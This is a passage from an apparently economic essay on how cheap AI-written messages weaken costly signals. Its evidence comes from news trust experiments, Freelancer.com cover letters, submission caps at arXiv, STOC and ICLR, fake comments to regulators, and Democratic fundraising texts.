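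This is consistent with the disclosure experiments, because nobody told these readers that AI was involved. Together, the results make the dilemma worse, since senders can gain trust by using AI if they hide it but lose some if they disclose it.

AI helped weak writers most. It raised perceived confidence by 18 points for people whose own writing made them seem unsure, but by less than 3 for those who already seemed confident. If everyone sounds equally sure and well educated, readers learn less about the writer from the writing, which is a particular problem for people who judge applications.

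### Who gains when people doubt everything

General suspicion could also help some senders, because people who can't tell real from fake may rely more on sources they already trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this with the respected German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*.

In early 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took a short picture quiz for the newspaper. A random half had to spot which pictures AI had made. They got 28% of the answers right, barely better than guessing among the four options. The others had to say where real news photographs had been taken, and got 88% right.

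The AI quiz raised people's concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It slightly lowered their trust in every news source the researchers asked about, including Süddeutsche Zeitung. The average fall was 0.05 standard deviations in the 2026 results, while Campante and colleagues had reported 0.1 a year earlier. Yet among the roughly 6,000 people whose reading the researchers could follow, those who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often over the next three days. Five months later, about 2.9% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with 4.1% of the other group. The researchers estimated that this would earn the newspaper an extra €456,000 a year.

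Readers can trust a source less and still use it more, because they compare it with other sources. Suppose a reader believes that a good newspaper is right 95% of the time and social media 80% of the time. After learning about fakes, she lowers those figures to 92% and 60%. She trusts both less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 15 points to 32, so she has more reason to read it.

The result probably doesn't apply to everyone. The participants already paid for a newspaper they trusted, and only the heavy readers visited more often. The quiz may also have partly advertised the newspaper as one that helps readers spot fakes. When the researchers surveyed a different sample in February 2026, a similar treatment no longer raised concern about misinformation, perhaps because people were already worried. The experiment was also about news pictures. No one has shown that a well-known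 charity gains in the same way when people start to doubt their email, and an unknown charity would have no existing loyalty to rely on.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, present a gloomier model. News producers earn money from visits and can publish truth or lies. A share ω of readers can tell the difference, and the rest can't. A lie costs a fraction θ of what a truthful report costs. If both kinds of reader value news equally, the model's condition for producers to publish only the truth simplifies to

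ω + θ > 1

Suppose 60% of readers can spot a lie. If lies cost half as much to produce as the truth, nobody publishes lies in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model. If AI cuts the cost of lies to 30% of the truth's, 59% of new information is false, assuming readers' time responds to more news as it does in the paper's graphs. At 10%, the false share is 97%. If AI also made truthful reporting cheaper by the same proportion, the share of lies wouldn't change. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think AI reduces the cost of lies more, because it can invent a story but can't go out and investigate one.

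Truthful producers can lose their income even if nobody lies, because people get the news from an AI summary and never visit the source. With the numbers the paper uses for its graphs, the long-run stock of truthful information falls by about a fifth when the share of reading time that goes to such summaries rises from 20% to 40%, and it falls to zero just above 50%. The numbers are illustrative, so the 50% isn't a forecast, but the model shows how a gradual loss of visits could end in a sudden collapse.

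The model leaves out reputation, which the German newspaper relied on. All producers in the model are alike, so a reader tired of lies has no trusted outlet to turn to. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite the German experiment and say that adding reputation could be important. But reputation helps only if people still visit the source. Campante and colleagues found that worried subscribers read their newspaper more, but didn't test whether they would keep doing so if an AI assistant offered them the same news for free.

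### How the telephone lost its audience

The telephone is an older example of a channel that became less useful to people who hadn't misused it. In 1997, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, got interviews from 36% of the households it sampled for a typical telephone survey. The rate fell to 9% by 2012 and 6% by 2018. Telemarketing and automated calls are an obvious possible cause, since people who expect a sales pitch hang up before learning that the caller is a pollster.

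Pew's figures for 1997 to 2012 split the decline into two parts. The share of households in which anyone answered fell from 90% to 62%, and the share of those that agreed to an interview fell from 43% to 14%. The second drop accounts for about three quarters of the total decline. Caller ID and answering machines, which help people avoid picking up, can't be the whole explanation, because people also became much less willing to talk once they had answered.

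Unwanted calls may not be the main reason fewer people answer telephone surveys. The response rate for the National Health Interview Survey, which the US government conducts mostly in person, also fell, from about 92% in 1997 to 64% in 2018. Busier lives, worries about privacy and declining trust in institutions could all have affected both kinds of survey. The telephone rate fell much further, which suggests that something about telephones added to the decline, but that could have been the switch to mobile phones over the same years. Telephone response also kept falling after 2003, when the United States let people opt out of most sales calls. Either those calls weren't the main cause, or people who had learned to distrust the phone still distrusted it after the calls became less frequent.

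Pew has since moved most of its American polling online. It now recruits people for its main survey panel by letter. Letters cost far more than phone calls once did, but people still open them.

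## Institutions that must read what they are sent

Some institutions have to read what they are sent, whereas a person who gets too many calls can stop answering the phone. An employer who advertises a job must choose among the applicants, and a journal that ignored its submissions would have nothing to publish. American government agencies must by law consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule. When AI makes it easier to write to these institutions, they must find more reading time, read less carefully, or choose in some other way. Many also lose information, because they used to learn something about a writer from the effort behind a letter.

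### What a good letter used to prove

A costly signal is a message that is informative because it is easier for good senders to produce than for bad ones. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if students learned nothing useful.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are strong candidates. An interview is worth three hours of effort to any of them. A letter tailored to the job takes a strong applicant one hour, because she already knows the work, and a weak applicant five. Only the strong applicants gain by writing one, so the employer can interview the 20 people who did. If AI lets everybody write such a letter in a minute, all 100 send one. An employer who picks a letter at random then finds a strong applicant only a fifth of the time, though the letters may be better written than before.

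The original letter worked because it took weak applicants longer to write. If it had taken everybody one hour, all 100 would have written one and the employer would have learned nothing from the letters. So making everyone fill in a longer form doesn't help an employer find the strong applicants, unless weak ones find the form harder.

### Job applications on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied whether letters worked this way on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers apply with an asking price and a short written proposal. They had an AI model score how closely each proposal for a coding job matched the job description, and used click records to measure how long the applicant spent on the proposal.

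Before ChatGPT and similar tools spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved the applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and applicants who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After AI tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

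Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. They could still see each applicant's price and reputation, but these visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less often when employers relied more on price.

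This hurt workers, whose wages fell by 5% and whose total gain from the market fell by 4%. Employers gained very slightly, because lower wages more than made up for less able workers. The total gain for both sides fell by only 1%, partly because nobody had to spend time writing any more. If that is right, employers on such a site have little financial reason to replace the information they lost, even though the best workers would benefit.

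The simulation is an extreme case. It also infers workers' ability from the effort and prices they chose, so the 19% figure depends on the model's assumptions about why people write good letters being correct.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) measures what happened after Freelancer.com introduced its writing tool in April 2023. With one click, the tool wrote a letter tailored to the job. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. The study covers 5.8 million applications for programming and internet-marketing jobs over eight months. The average job drew 51 applicants, who soon used the tool for about a sixth of all letters.

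Applicants whose earlier letters were the least tailored gained the most from the tool, which made applicants harder to tell apart. The correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters had taken effort, so people who still wrote their own got less credit for their effort.

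This is a before-and-after comparison, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool came out, so the tool may not be the only cause. But the link weakened within the first month, and most among experienced employers, who were best able to notice a change in the letters.

Employers turned to applicants' work histories instead. The correlation between an applicant's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, and being contacted rose by 22%. This favours established workers over newcomers. If Galdin and Silbert's 3% is roughly right, employers also replaced an informative signal with a poor guide to ability, although reputation may indicate other useful things, such as whether someone meets deadlines.

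Cui and colleagues found no change in how often employers hired, what they paid, or how often workers completed jobs. This is consistent with the simulation, which predicted that hiring would fall by just 1.5% even if letters became worthless. In practice, the link between letters and being contacted weakened by about half, though the link between letters and getting an offer disappeared. Employers could also have hired as many people as before but picked worse ones, which wouldn't show up in the number of hires.

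Effort may still matter. Most people submitted the tool's letters with little or no editing. When the same worker spent longer editing, the chance of an offer was higher by 0.29 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra time, which is about two thirds of the average offer rate for letters written with the tool. But people may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing itself may not cause the higher offer rate.

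### How strong applicants might stand out again

In two theoretical papers from 2026, strong applicants can again set themselves apart when everyone has AI, though this sometimes has serious drawbacks.

In Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), *AI and the Market for Signals*, workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Strong workers can still prove themselves by submitting more than a weak worker would be willing to buy. Suppose looking strong is worth $60 to anyone. If AI output costs $10 a page, a weak worker will buy at most six pages, so a strong worker must submit slightly more than that. If a page costs ten cents, the number rises to 600. (This example is simplified, since strong workers in the model produce some or all of their pages themselves.) Unless AI is very cheap, the strongest workers work harder than they did before AI existed. As the price of AI approaches zero, the amount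 strong workers must submit grows without limit, and they no longer gain anything by proving themselves.

Nobody in the model has to spend time reading those 600 pages. A real employer would stop long before the end, so applicants couldn't prove themselves by sending more pages, though some might still try.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, adds a second kind of evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. Suppose again that an interview is worth three hours of effort. Each hour of the trial takes an hour's worth of effort from a weak applicant but only half that from a strong one. A trial slightly over three hours long keeps weak applicants away and requires about an hour and a half of effort from strong ones. If the employer can supervise only two hours per person, strong applicants must make up the difference with letters so elaborate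 that matching them would take a weak applicant another hour of effort, even with AI. When that takes too much work, strong applicants stop trying to stand out and everyone sends the same thing.

Supervising work trials is expensive. If ten of the 51 applicants for a job on Freelancer.com took a three-hour trial, someone would have to supervise 30 hours of work to fill a job that might pay $100. Trials make more sense for permanent jobs, where a bad hire costs much more.

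In Vaccari's model, more checking can even leave an employer knowing less. If a single company sells the AI, it designs and prices the product for a particular kind of customer. Raising the minimum amount of supervised testing can lead it to stop serving strong applicants and serve weak ones instead, in a market where all applicants look alike. This result depends on the company having no competitors. When several companies sell the same existing technology, competition drives the price down to the cost of computing, and applicants' signals reveal their ability. The market for general chatbots is closer to this competitive case, although a job site that includes its own writing tool in a membership is a bit more like the single seller.

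### Limits on each sender

Scientific conferences and archives have responded to the extra volume more directly, by limiting how many papers a person can submit. Reading a paper properly takes much longer than reading a cover letter. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, about three experts review each submission. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) assumes two hours per review, or 184,000 hours for the 30,709 papers NeurIPS received in 2026. About three quarters of that time went to papers the conference rejected.

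Reviewers who don't have time to read everything they are sent may judge it less well. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Innovating with Generative AI* that having many ideas to assess pushes evaluators towards rules of thumb that count against novelty.

Reviewers' mistakes also encourage people to send more. NeurIPS has twice given a sample of papers to two separate committees, and each time the second rejected about half of what the first had accepted. In a simulation that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to those experiments, a paper in the bottom half by quality is accepted 5% of the time. Someone who submits 20 such papers therefore has a 64% chance of at least one acceptance, and reviewing them takes 120 hours of experts' time. With a limit of five papers, the chance falls to 23% and the reviewing time to 30 hours.

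A cap can limit how much work any one person makes for reviewers, but the total also depends on how many people submit. Suppose 900 people submit one paper each in a month, 80 submit two, and 20 submit ten, for a total of 1,260. A limit of two per person removes 160 papers, or 13%. If the number of people submitting then grows by 15%, the total returns to about 1,260.

### What arXiv's first month showed

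arXiv is the main website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which announced a limit of two submissions per person per month from October 1. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending large numbers of poor papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the volunteer moderators' time.

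arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). About 21,000 people could reach that total by each sending two papers, the monthly limit. The limit applies to whoever submits a paper, so the astronomy blog telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Five collaborators can still post ten papers a month. Rejected papers count too, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), so resubmitting doesn't get around the limit.

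One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the cap reduced submissions, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Over the previous two years, submissions grew by an average of 2.8% a month. At that rate, arXiv would have received about 41,500 in October, 600 fewer than it did. But growth isn't that steady, and conference deadlines can easily change the total by a few hundred papers. For instance, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) told authors in its *Call for Papers* to post their work on arXiv before a 2 November deadline. STOC later decided to publish the submissions itself, but some authors may have posted theirs anyway. The number of papers STOC received was nearly as large as arXiv's entire increase in submissions from September to October.

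The total is also a poor measure of what arXiv wanted to achieve. If the cap stopped a few hundred people from sending ten weak papers each, moderators could have less work even if ordinary researchers sent more. Useful evidence would include papers per submitter, the share that moderators reject, and the number of support tickets, which reached almost 9,000 in September. The cap was a smaller change than it seems, because moderators could already limit people who submitted far too much. Boboris described it as a stopgap while arXiv works out new rules and improves its tools.

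arXiv can also suspend people for a year if they submit unchecked AI output. The CERN Courier (2026) explains that this requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. A penalty like this costs careful authors only the time it takes to check their references, whereas a cap also stops a careful author with three good papers. But it won't catch a dull paper whose references are all real.

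### Five papers and a video

STOC, which usually received about 800 submissions, limited each author to five papers for its 2027 conference. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list then showed 1,665 papers.

STOC counts every author on a paper, so co-authors can't take turns submitting as they can on arXiv. Five people who put all their names on every paper can submit five papers. They could submit 25 if each paper had only one name, but the other four would then give up credit for their work on it. Even so, submissions to STOC doubled. Two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had grown by 50% and 66%. The cap probably didn't cause STOC's faster growth, but it clearly didn't keep submissions near their old level.

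One of the new rules is closer to a costly signal. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a video of 20 to 30 minutes for each paper, in which one of the authors appears and explains the work. Someone who understands the proof could record this in an afternoon, while someone who got it from an AI model would first have to learn it. Reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. The signal is weakened because AI can help prepare the slides and an author could read out an AI-written script.

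The figure of 1,665 comes from a copy of the list taken before the videos were due on 16 November, and STOC treats papers without a video as withdrawn. The number of papers withdrawn this way would be a better test of the video rule. Watching every video would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee, so reviewers don't have to watch them. If authors expect nobody to watch, the video loses much of its value as a signal, though recording it still takes time.

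### Whom the limits keep out

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) limited each author to 20 papers for 2027. ICLR acknowledged that fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before. Under a tighter rule for newcomers, a person can be on only one paper with no author qualified to review for the conference. Submissions still rose to about 60,000, three times the previous year's total.

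Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR's newcomer rule and two stricter limits. One admits a paper only if the conference has previously accepted work by at least one of its authors. The other allows each lead author up to two papers of their choice. The final column shows the share of blocked papers from people in their first year of submitting, who made up 29% of all authors.

| Limit | Reviewing time saved | Share of the best 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by new authors |
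|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91% | |
| ICLR's newcomer rule | 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Past acceptance required | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24% | 89% | 29% |

Only the limit of two papers saves much time, partly because it stops prolific authors from submitting some very good third and fourth papers. Requiring a past acceptance does little to raise quality because past acceptances were partly luck. In the simulation, people with a past acceptance are only slightly more able than people without one.

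The simulation may make ICLR's rule look worse than it is, because it treats newcomers as being as able as everybody else. ICLR's records suggest that the papers it wanted to limit were weaker on average. In 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no author qualified to review. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Still, some were excellent, and a newcomer with two excellent papers can now submit only one without finding a qualified co-author. The organisers also worry that established researchers will offer to add their names to papers they didn't work on.

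Caps can also hurt people who never exceeded them. Suppose the limit is five papers per author and a professor is on six, each with a different student. The conference has to reject one, and it may be that student's only paper. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025) proves that when more than three authors are involved, no system can always reject only the over-limit authors' excess papers without harming their co-authors.

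Research funders face the same problem. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, after one person submitted more than 40 in a single round. Few researchers had been sending more than six, so the rule stops extreme cases but still allows everyone else to apply more often than before, up to the limit.

Arbuzov and colleagues propose instead that one author of every submitted paper help rank short summaries of other submissions, and that only the best-ranked papers get full reviews. Reading capacity would then grow with the number of submissions, and each paper would take about 3.4 hours of experts' time instead of six. At ALMA, an observatory in Chile, astronomers who apply for telescope time already rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Arbuzov and colleagues' plan assumes that authors judge a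 summary as accurately as today's reviewers judge a full paper, which nobody has measured. That assumption looks weakest for the submissions that worry conferences most, because people who don't understand their own AI-written papers won't be much help in judging other papers.

### Comments and letters to government

Government agencies were receiving floods of cheap messages before modern AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted 8.5 million in real people's names, mostly without their consent, and a college student who opposed the repeal had submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

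Many mass comments used to share the same wording, so officials could group them and read one copy. AI makes this harder because it can word every comment differently. In 2019, Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments on the plan on the government's website before Weiss withdrew them. People who later tried to tell the AI comments from human ones did no better than chance.

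In principle, the number of comments shouldn't affect an agency's decision, because comments aren't votes. An agency has to respond to a significant argument whether one person makes it or a million do. Extra comments do harm because it takes time to find the new arguments among the repeated ones.

Legislators are more exposed, because they use their mail to judge how many constituents care about an issue, and how strongly. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. In results published in 2023, the reply rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students' emails. The replies show that legislators' offices mostly treated the AI's letters as real, but not that the letters changed anyone's vote.

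Yet the effort of writing a letter was never a very good guide to how much a constituent cared. A retired lawyer who is mildly annoyed by a new bus timetable might write a fine letter in 20 minutes, while a cleaner who will lose her job because of it, and who writes English with difficulty, might need four hours. If the lawyer writes and the cleaner doesn't, the legislator hears from the person who cares less. The time a job applicant needs to write a letter is at least some evidence of their ability to do the work, but the time a constituent needs mostly reflects their skill at writing letters.

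AI lets the cleaner write too, and a crackdown on AI-written letters would silence people like her. Strict limits on how often each person can write would harm her less, since she has only one thing to say. But those limits would require identity checks, because a sender could evade them by inventing a million names. Such checks would burden people who lack documents or fear giving their names to the government.

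A legislator who only wants to know how many people care can commission a poll of randomly chosen constituents, because nobody can increase their chance of selection by sending more letters. The poll also reaches people who never thought of writing, but it won't reveal a problem the pollster didn't know to ask about, whereas the cleaner's letter might.

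## When senders hold back

Conferences can cap submissions because they run the submission process. No comparable body controls how many fundraising texts and charity letters a donor receives, so much of the restraint has to come from the senders. They may hold back because an extra message would cost them more than it earns, or because they have agreed to.

### One more message

Suppose a sender is deciding whether to write to its list once more. The message earns *b* after delivery costs. It also costs the sender *a* in later income, because some subscribers leave. And it makes people pay less attention to everyone's messages, which costs all the senders together *h*. This sender bears a share *s* of that loss, so sending pays when

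b > a + s × h

Suppose a message brings its sender a benefit of b = 1, costs a = 0.3 to send, and causes a loss of h = 2 that all senders share. With twenty equal senders, each bears a twentieth of the loss, or 0.1. The cost and loss to the sender then total 0.4, which is less than the benefit, so it sends the message. A sole sender would bear the whole loss, bringing the total to 2.3, so it would not send the message.

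| Equal senders | Share of the loss each bears | Cost to the one that sends | Its net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.30 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.97 | +0.03 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.40 | +0.60 |

The senders as a group lose 1.3 in every row, but with three or more of them, each has a reason to send anyway. A sender has this reason when its share of h is below (b − a) / h, which is 35% with these invented numbers.

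If all twenty send, each ends up 1.3 worse off than if nobody had. A sender that holds back alone does even worse, because it loses 1.9 to the other nineteen messages and gains nothing from sending its own. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each sender's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off.

The inequality leaves out the receivers' time, so even a sole sender may send more messages than receivers would like. It also overstates the benefit of election campaign messages. If a text wins a vote or a donation that would have gone to a rival, the sender gains but senders as a group don't.

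### What makes restraint pay

Senders have the most reason to hold back when they send a large share of the messages in a channel. An app's owner, for example, bears nearly all of the loss when people stop looking at the app's notifications. This fits Facebook's experience, as it gained from sending fewer notifications.

A private list has a similar effect because the sender bears the whole loss instead of sharing it with others. When one of the Dutch charities sent an extra letter, later gifts to that charity fell, but gifts to the others didn't. In the example, a sender that bore the whole loss of 2.3 would hold back no matter how many rivals it had. Political lists are much less private, since campaigns and committees rent them from one another.

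A sender also has more reason to hold back the longer it expects to be around. Suppose it loses 0.05 a month when subscribers leave. A candidate six months from election day loses 0.3, the figure used above, and sends. A party committee looking two years ahead loses 1.2 and holds back, even if it bears only a twentieth of the shared loss.

Senders who can't gain by holding back alone might still agree to do it together. Suppose the twenty senders agree not to send an extra weekly message during a ten-week campaign. A sender who cheats gains 0.6 a week until the others notice, then loses 1.3 a week once everybody is sending the extra message. Cheating leaves a sender better off only if nobody notices for about seven weeks, so agreements work better when senders can see what the others are doing. But cheating in the last week has no later consequences, and since everyone knows this, the agreement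 may break down before then.

A penalty can keep senders to an agreement if it outweighs the gain from cheating. If an enforcer catches one cheat in ten, the fine has to be more than six times what the message earns.

### Democratic fundraising

American political fundraising meets few of these conditions. Candidates and political action committees (PACs), which raise money to influence elections, write to many of the same people. *Tragedy of the Common Texts* (2024) includes a count by John Ray, a pollster and Democratic donor, of the spam texts he received on a single phone. They came from 40 organisations over about a year, and rose from roughly one a day to nearly three a day by October 2024. Texts from candidates' own campaigns would have added to that. If the 40 organisations split any shared loss equally, each would bear 2.5% of it. They had only 28 treasurers, so some may have been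 the same sender, but with an equal split among 28 senders, each would still bear less than 4%.

In an investigation published in August 2026, the political scientist Adam Bonica combined more than 300 million donations in federal records with voter lists that give people's ages. Democrats' fundraising costs rose from 8 cents of every dollar in 2008 to more than 50 cents in 2024. The New Republic's *Democrats Text You for Cash. Most of It Never Buys Ads* (2026) puts the cost at $65 of every $100 raised by text, but it draws on an article by Bonica and Jake Grumbach, so it isn't independent confirmation.

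A crowded channel should make each dollar more expensive to raise, as these figures suggest, but other changes could have the same effect. Election filings don't record the hours a candidate spends phoning donors, so switching to a texting firm raises the recorded cost even if donors are no more tired of appeals than before.

The average can also hide texts that lose money. Suppose a committee spends $20 to raise its first $100 and another $55 to raise the next $50. Overall, it has spent 50 cents per dollar raised, but it lost $5 on the second round. A consultant who earns a percentage of donations would still want to send the second round.

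Bonica uses the term "spam PACs" for groups that raise money through high-pressure mass appeals and spend much of it on more appeals. *Democrats Really, Really, Really Don’t Want People Investigating Their Scammy Fundraising* (Lehmann, 2026) reports that about 138,000 donors, less than 1% of all Democratic donors, gave almost half of the $1.4 billion that spam PACs have raised since 2017, or nearly $5,000 each. These donors are 75 years old on average, and each has given at least 100 times.

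Such donors give senders less reason to hold back. A million texts at three cents each cost $30,000, which the PAC recovers if 2,000 people give $15. If some of the other 998,000 delete the text and decide never to give to a Democrat again, the PAC loses little, because they weren't giving to it anyway. In the inequality, *a* is small and most of the damage is in *h*. The frantic wording may even help the sender by putting off everyone except the people most likely to pay, as Herley thought absurd scam emails did.

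Candidates who don't hire the firms that spam PACs use appear to give up a lot of money. About 20% of Democratic candidates for Congress hired these firms, and they raised $570 million from the 138,000 frequent donors. The other 80% raised $37 million from the same donors. On average, each candidate who hired the firms raised about 60 times as much as each who didn't, though much of that gap may exist because the firms' clients were in famous, expensive races and would have raised more anyway. Ray adds that candidates who receive money from these groups would be irrational, in the short run, to criticise them.

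Bonica found that the Democrats' House and Senate campaign committees sent similarly aggressive appeals and relied heavily on the same donors. This is harder to explain, because party committees outlive any candidate and suffer from damage to the whole party's reputation, so the inequality suggests they should be among the first to hold back. Perhaps their share of the channel is still too small, or their leaders are thinking only about the next election.

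### What the accused groups say

Bonica's largest case is a network of PACs around the Progressive Turnout Project, which had raised more than $390 million from individuals by the end of 2025. Bonica estimates that the network spent $249 million of this, or 64%, on fundraising, about $100 million on field work and getting people to vote, and only about $20 million on contributions to candidates or spending on their behalf. The group's lawyers put fundraising at $177 million, or 45%, and said more than half of the budget went to contacting voters.

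Most of the gap comes from $48 million of Facebook ads, which the group recorded as "digital organizing" and Bonica counted as fundraising because nearly all of them asked for money. An ad can both organize people and raise money, so neither label is completely right. But even by the group's own figures, nearly half of what people gave went to fundraising.

An earlier dispute shows how much such choices matter. Bonica's *The Mothership Vortex* (2025) reported that PACs linked to Mothership Strategies, a fundraising firm, had raised $678 million and passed on at most $11 million, or 1.6%, to candidates and party committees. That figure left out advertising the PACs had bought to help candidates. Micah Sifry's *Bad News and Good News on the Fundraising Front* (2025) suggested that counting it would bring the share to 8% or 9%, but Sifry withdrew part of the calculation when one of the PACs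 disputed the numbers. In a later update, Bonica said a very generous reading might give 10% to 20%. Mothership called the investigation "completely inaccurate" and said it passed most of the money it received straight on to its clients' other suppliers.

The later investigation has a different weakness. Bonica classified PACs as spam partly because they had many donors over 65, a core of people who gave hundreds of times, and high fundraising costs, so it's no surprise that spam PACs have these traits. The amounts of money are still informative, as is the rise in costs across the party, which doesn't depend on the label. Bonica has also published the code and the reasons for individual classifications.

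Lawyers for the two party committees said the committees don't target older people and lack the data to do so. Mothership's lawyers argued that older people are more engaged in politics and have more money to give. Neither point contradicts Bonica's main claim, which is about who responds. But the median donor to a candidate in 2020 was 59, so engagement and money alone probably don't explain an average age of 75.

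The New York Times and The Bulwark both worked on the investigation and then decided not to publish it. The Times has said the piece was never fully fact-checked, which Bonica disputes. In *The Bulwark Killed an Investigation into Political Fundraising Spam* (2026), Bonica quotes a Bulwark editor as saying that the groups "haven't offered one genuine factual correction". This is Bonica's side of the story, and Bonica is a Democrat who openly wants the party to change.

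None of these records include message counts. They can show that fundraising has become more expensive and that a small number of people pay for much of it, but not how many donors stopped giving because of the texts. Bonica warns that Republicans went through this first and raised less from small and mid-sized donors in 2024 than in 2022. Fatigue could explain the drop, but donors may also have had less money to spare or liked the candidates less.

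### ActBlue's rules

ActBlue, the main platform for online donations to Democrats, has more reason to worry about donor fatigue than any single PAC. It earns a fee on donations to thousands of groups, so it loses money when one group's messages lead someone to stop giving to all of them. Its chief executive, Regina Wallace-Jones, made this argument when announcing stricter rules in August 2025. Sifry quotes her as writing that supporters who feel bombarded or misled "often stop giving altogether".

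But ActBlue's interests differ slightly from those of the senders as a whole, because its fee doesn't depend on what a sender has left after costs. If a PAC spends $100 on texts to raise $100, the PAC gains nothing, but ActBlue still gets its fee.

ActBlue's rules, which took effect on August 20, mostly concern honesty. They forbid groups from impersonating candidates, inventing voting records or memberships, or promising to match donations when they can't prove a match exists. Solicitations must include a way to opt out. ActBlue doesn't limit how many messages a group may send, but it will investigate after repeated complaints about "excessive or aggressive solicitations".

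ActBlue has published its enforcement figures in *Our Progress on Account Use Policy Enforcement*, *Protecting the Movement* (2026) and *Reinforcing Trust* (2026).

| Period | Groups removed for good | Groups that corrected their practices | Groups under monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to November 2025 | 16 | 44 | 96 |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | 27 | 24 | 72 |
| From April 2026 | 7 | 18 | 84 |

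By early 2026 it had also turned away 63 groups before they could start raising money. Still, Bonica counted 58 new Democratic spam PACs that had begun raising money since the 2024 election, slightly more than the 50 groups ActBlue removed. (The two counts use different definitions and periods, so this is only a rough comparison.)

The clearest improvement was in matching offers. In the two weeks after the November 2025 election, groups created 92% fewer matching forms than the average for previous cycles. Some of the drop may be because 2025 was a quiet election year, but its size suggests that the rule worked. ActBlue hosts the forms, so it can easily spot a violation and take the page down, but it can't see how many texts a group sends through another company.

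Other violations are harder to catch. ActBlue says in *Protecting Against Impersonation and Unauthorized Use* that ActBlue generally waits for complaints unless a group shows a pattern of violations. If a PAC uses a candidate's picture without permission but doesn't pretend to be the candidate, only the candidate or an authorised representative can complain, and a candidate who benefits from the PAC's money has little reason to do so.

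Donations to spam PACs were 33% higher in the four months after the rules took effect than in the same months of 2023. The rules didn't put these groups out of business, but donations might have risen more without them. Democrats in 2025 were out of power and angry at a Republican president, and may have given more to Democratic groups in general. A better test would compare the growth in donations to spam PACs with the growth in donations to other Democratic groups over the same months.

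ActBlue said in the summer of 2026 that donors were facing more appeals than at any time since it adopted the rules. With midterm elections less than three months away, that would probably have happened under any rules that didn't limit the number of appeals.

### A code that did limit volume

American television stations once had such a limit. In 1952 their trade association, the National Association of Broadcasters, introduced a voluntary code. According to Judge Harold Greene's March 1982 opinion in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, the code allowed stations affiliated with a network to show at most nine and a half minutes of commercials an hour in prime time and 16 minutes at other times. They could generally interrupt a prime-time programme four times an hour. By 1978 more than 65% of commercial stations had signed up, and they accounted for about 85% of viewing.

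The code met several of the conditions for restraint. Its members made up most of the channel, expected to be in business for decades, and could check on one another by turning on a television. But the penalty was weak, because a station that broke the rules could lose only the right to display the association's "Seal of Good Practice".

Restraint was probably also profitable, because stations could charge more for advertising time when there was less of it. The US government sued over this in 1979, and the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) explains that the government saw the code as restricting the supply of television advertising. Viewers may have liked the limits, but advertisers paid more because of them, and perhaps so did people who bought the advertised products.

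Greene never decided whether the limits on advertising time were illegal. He struck down a rule against advertising two products in a commercial shorter than a minute, because it made companies buy more time than they wanted. He left the other limits for a trial, partly because he wasn't sure that they were what kept advertising down. Broadcasters had limited airtime and already had to serve the public interest to keep their licences, which could also have kept it down.

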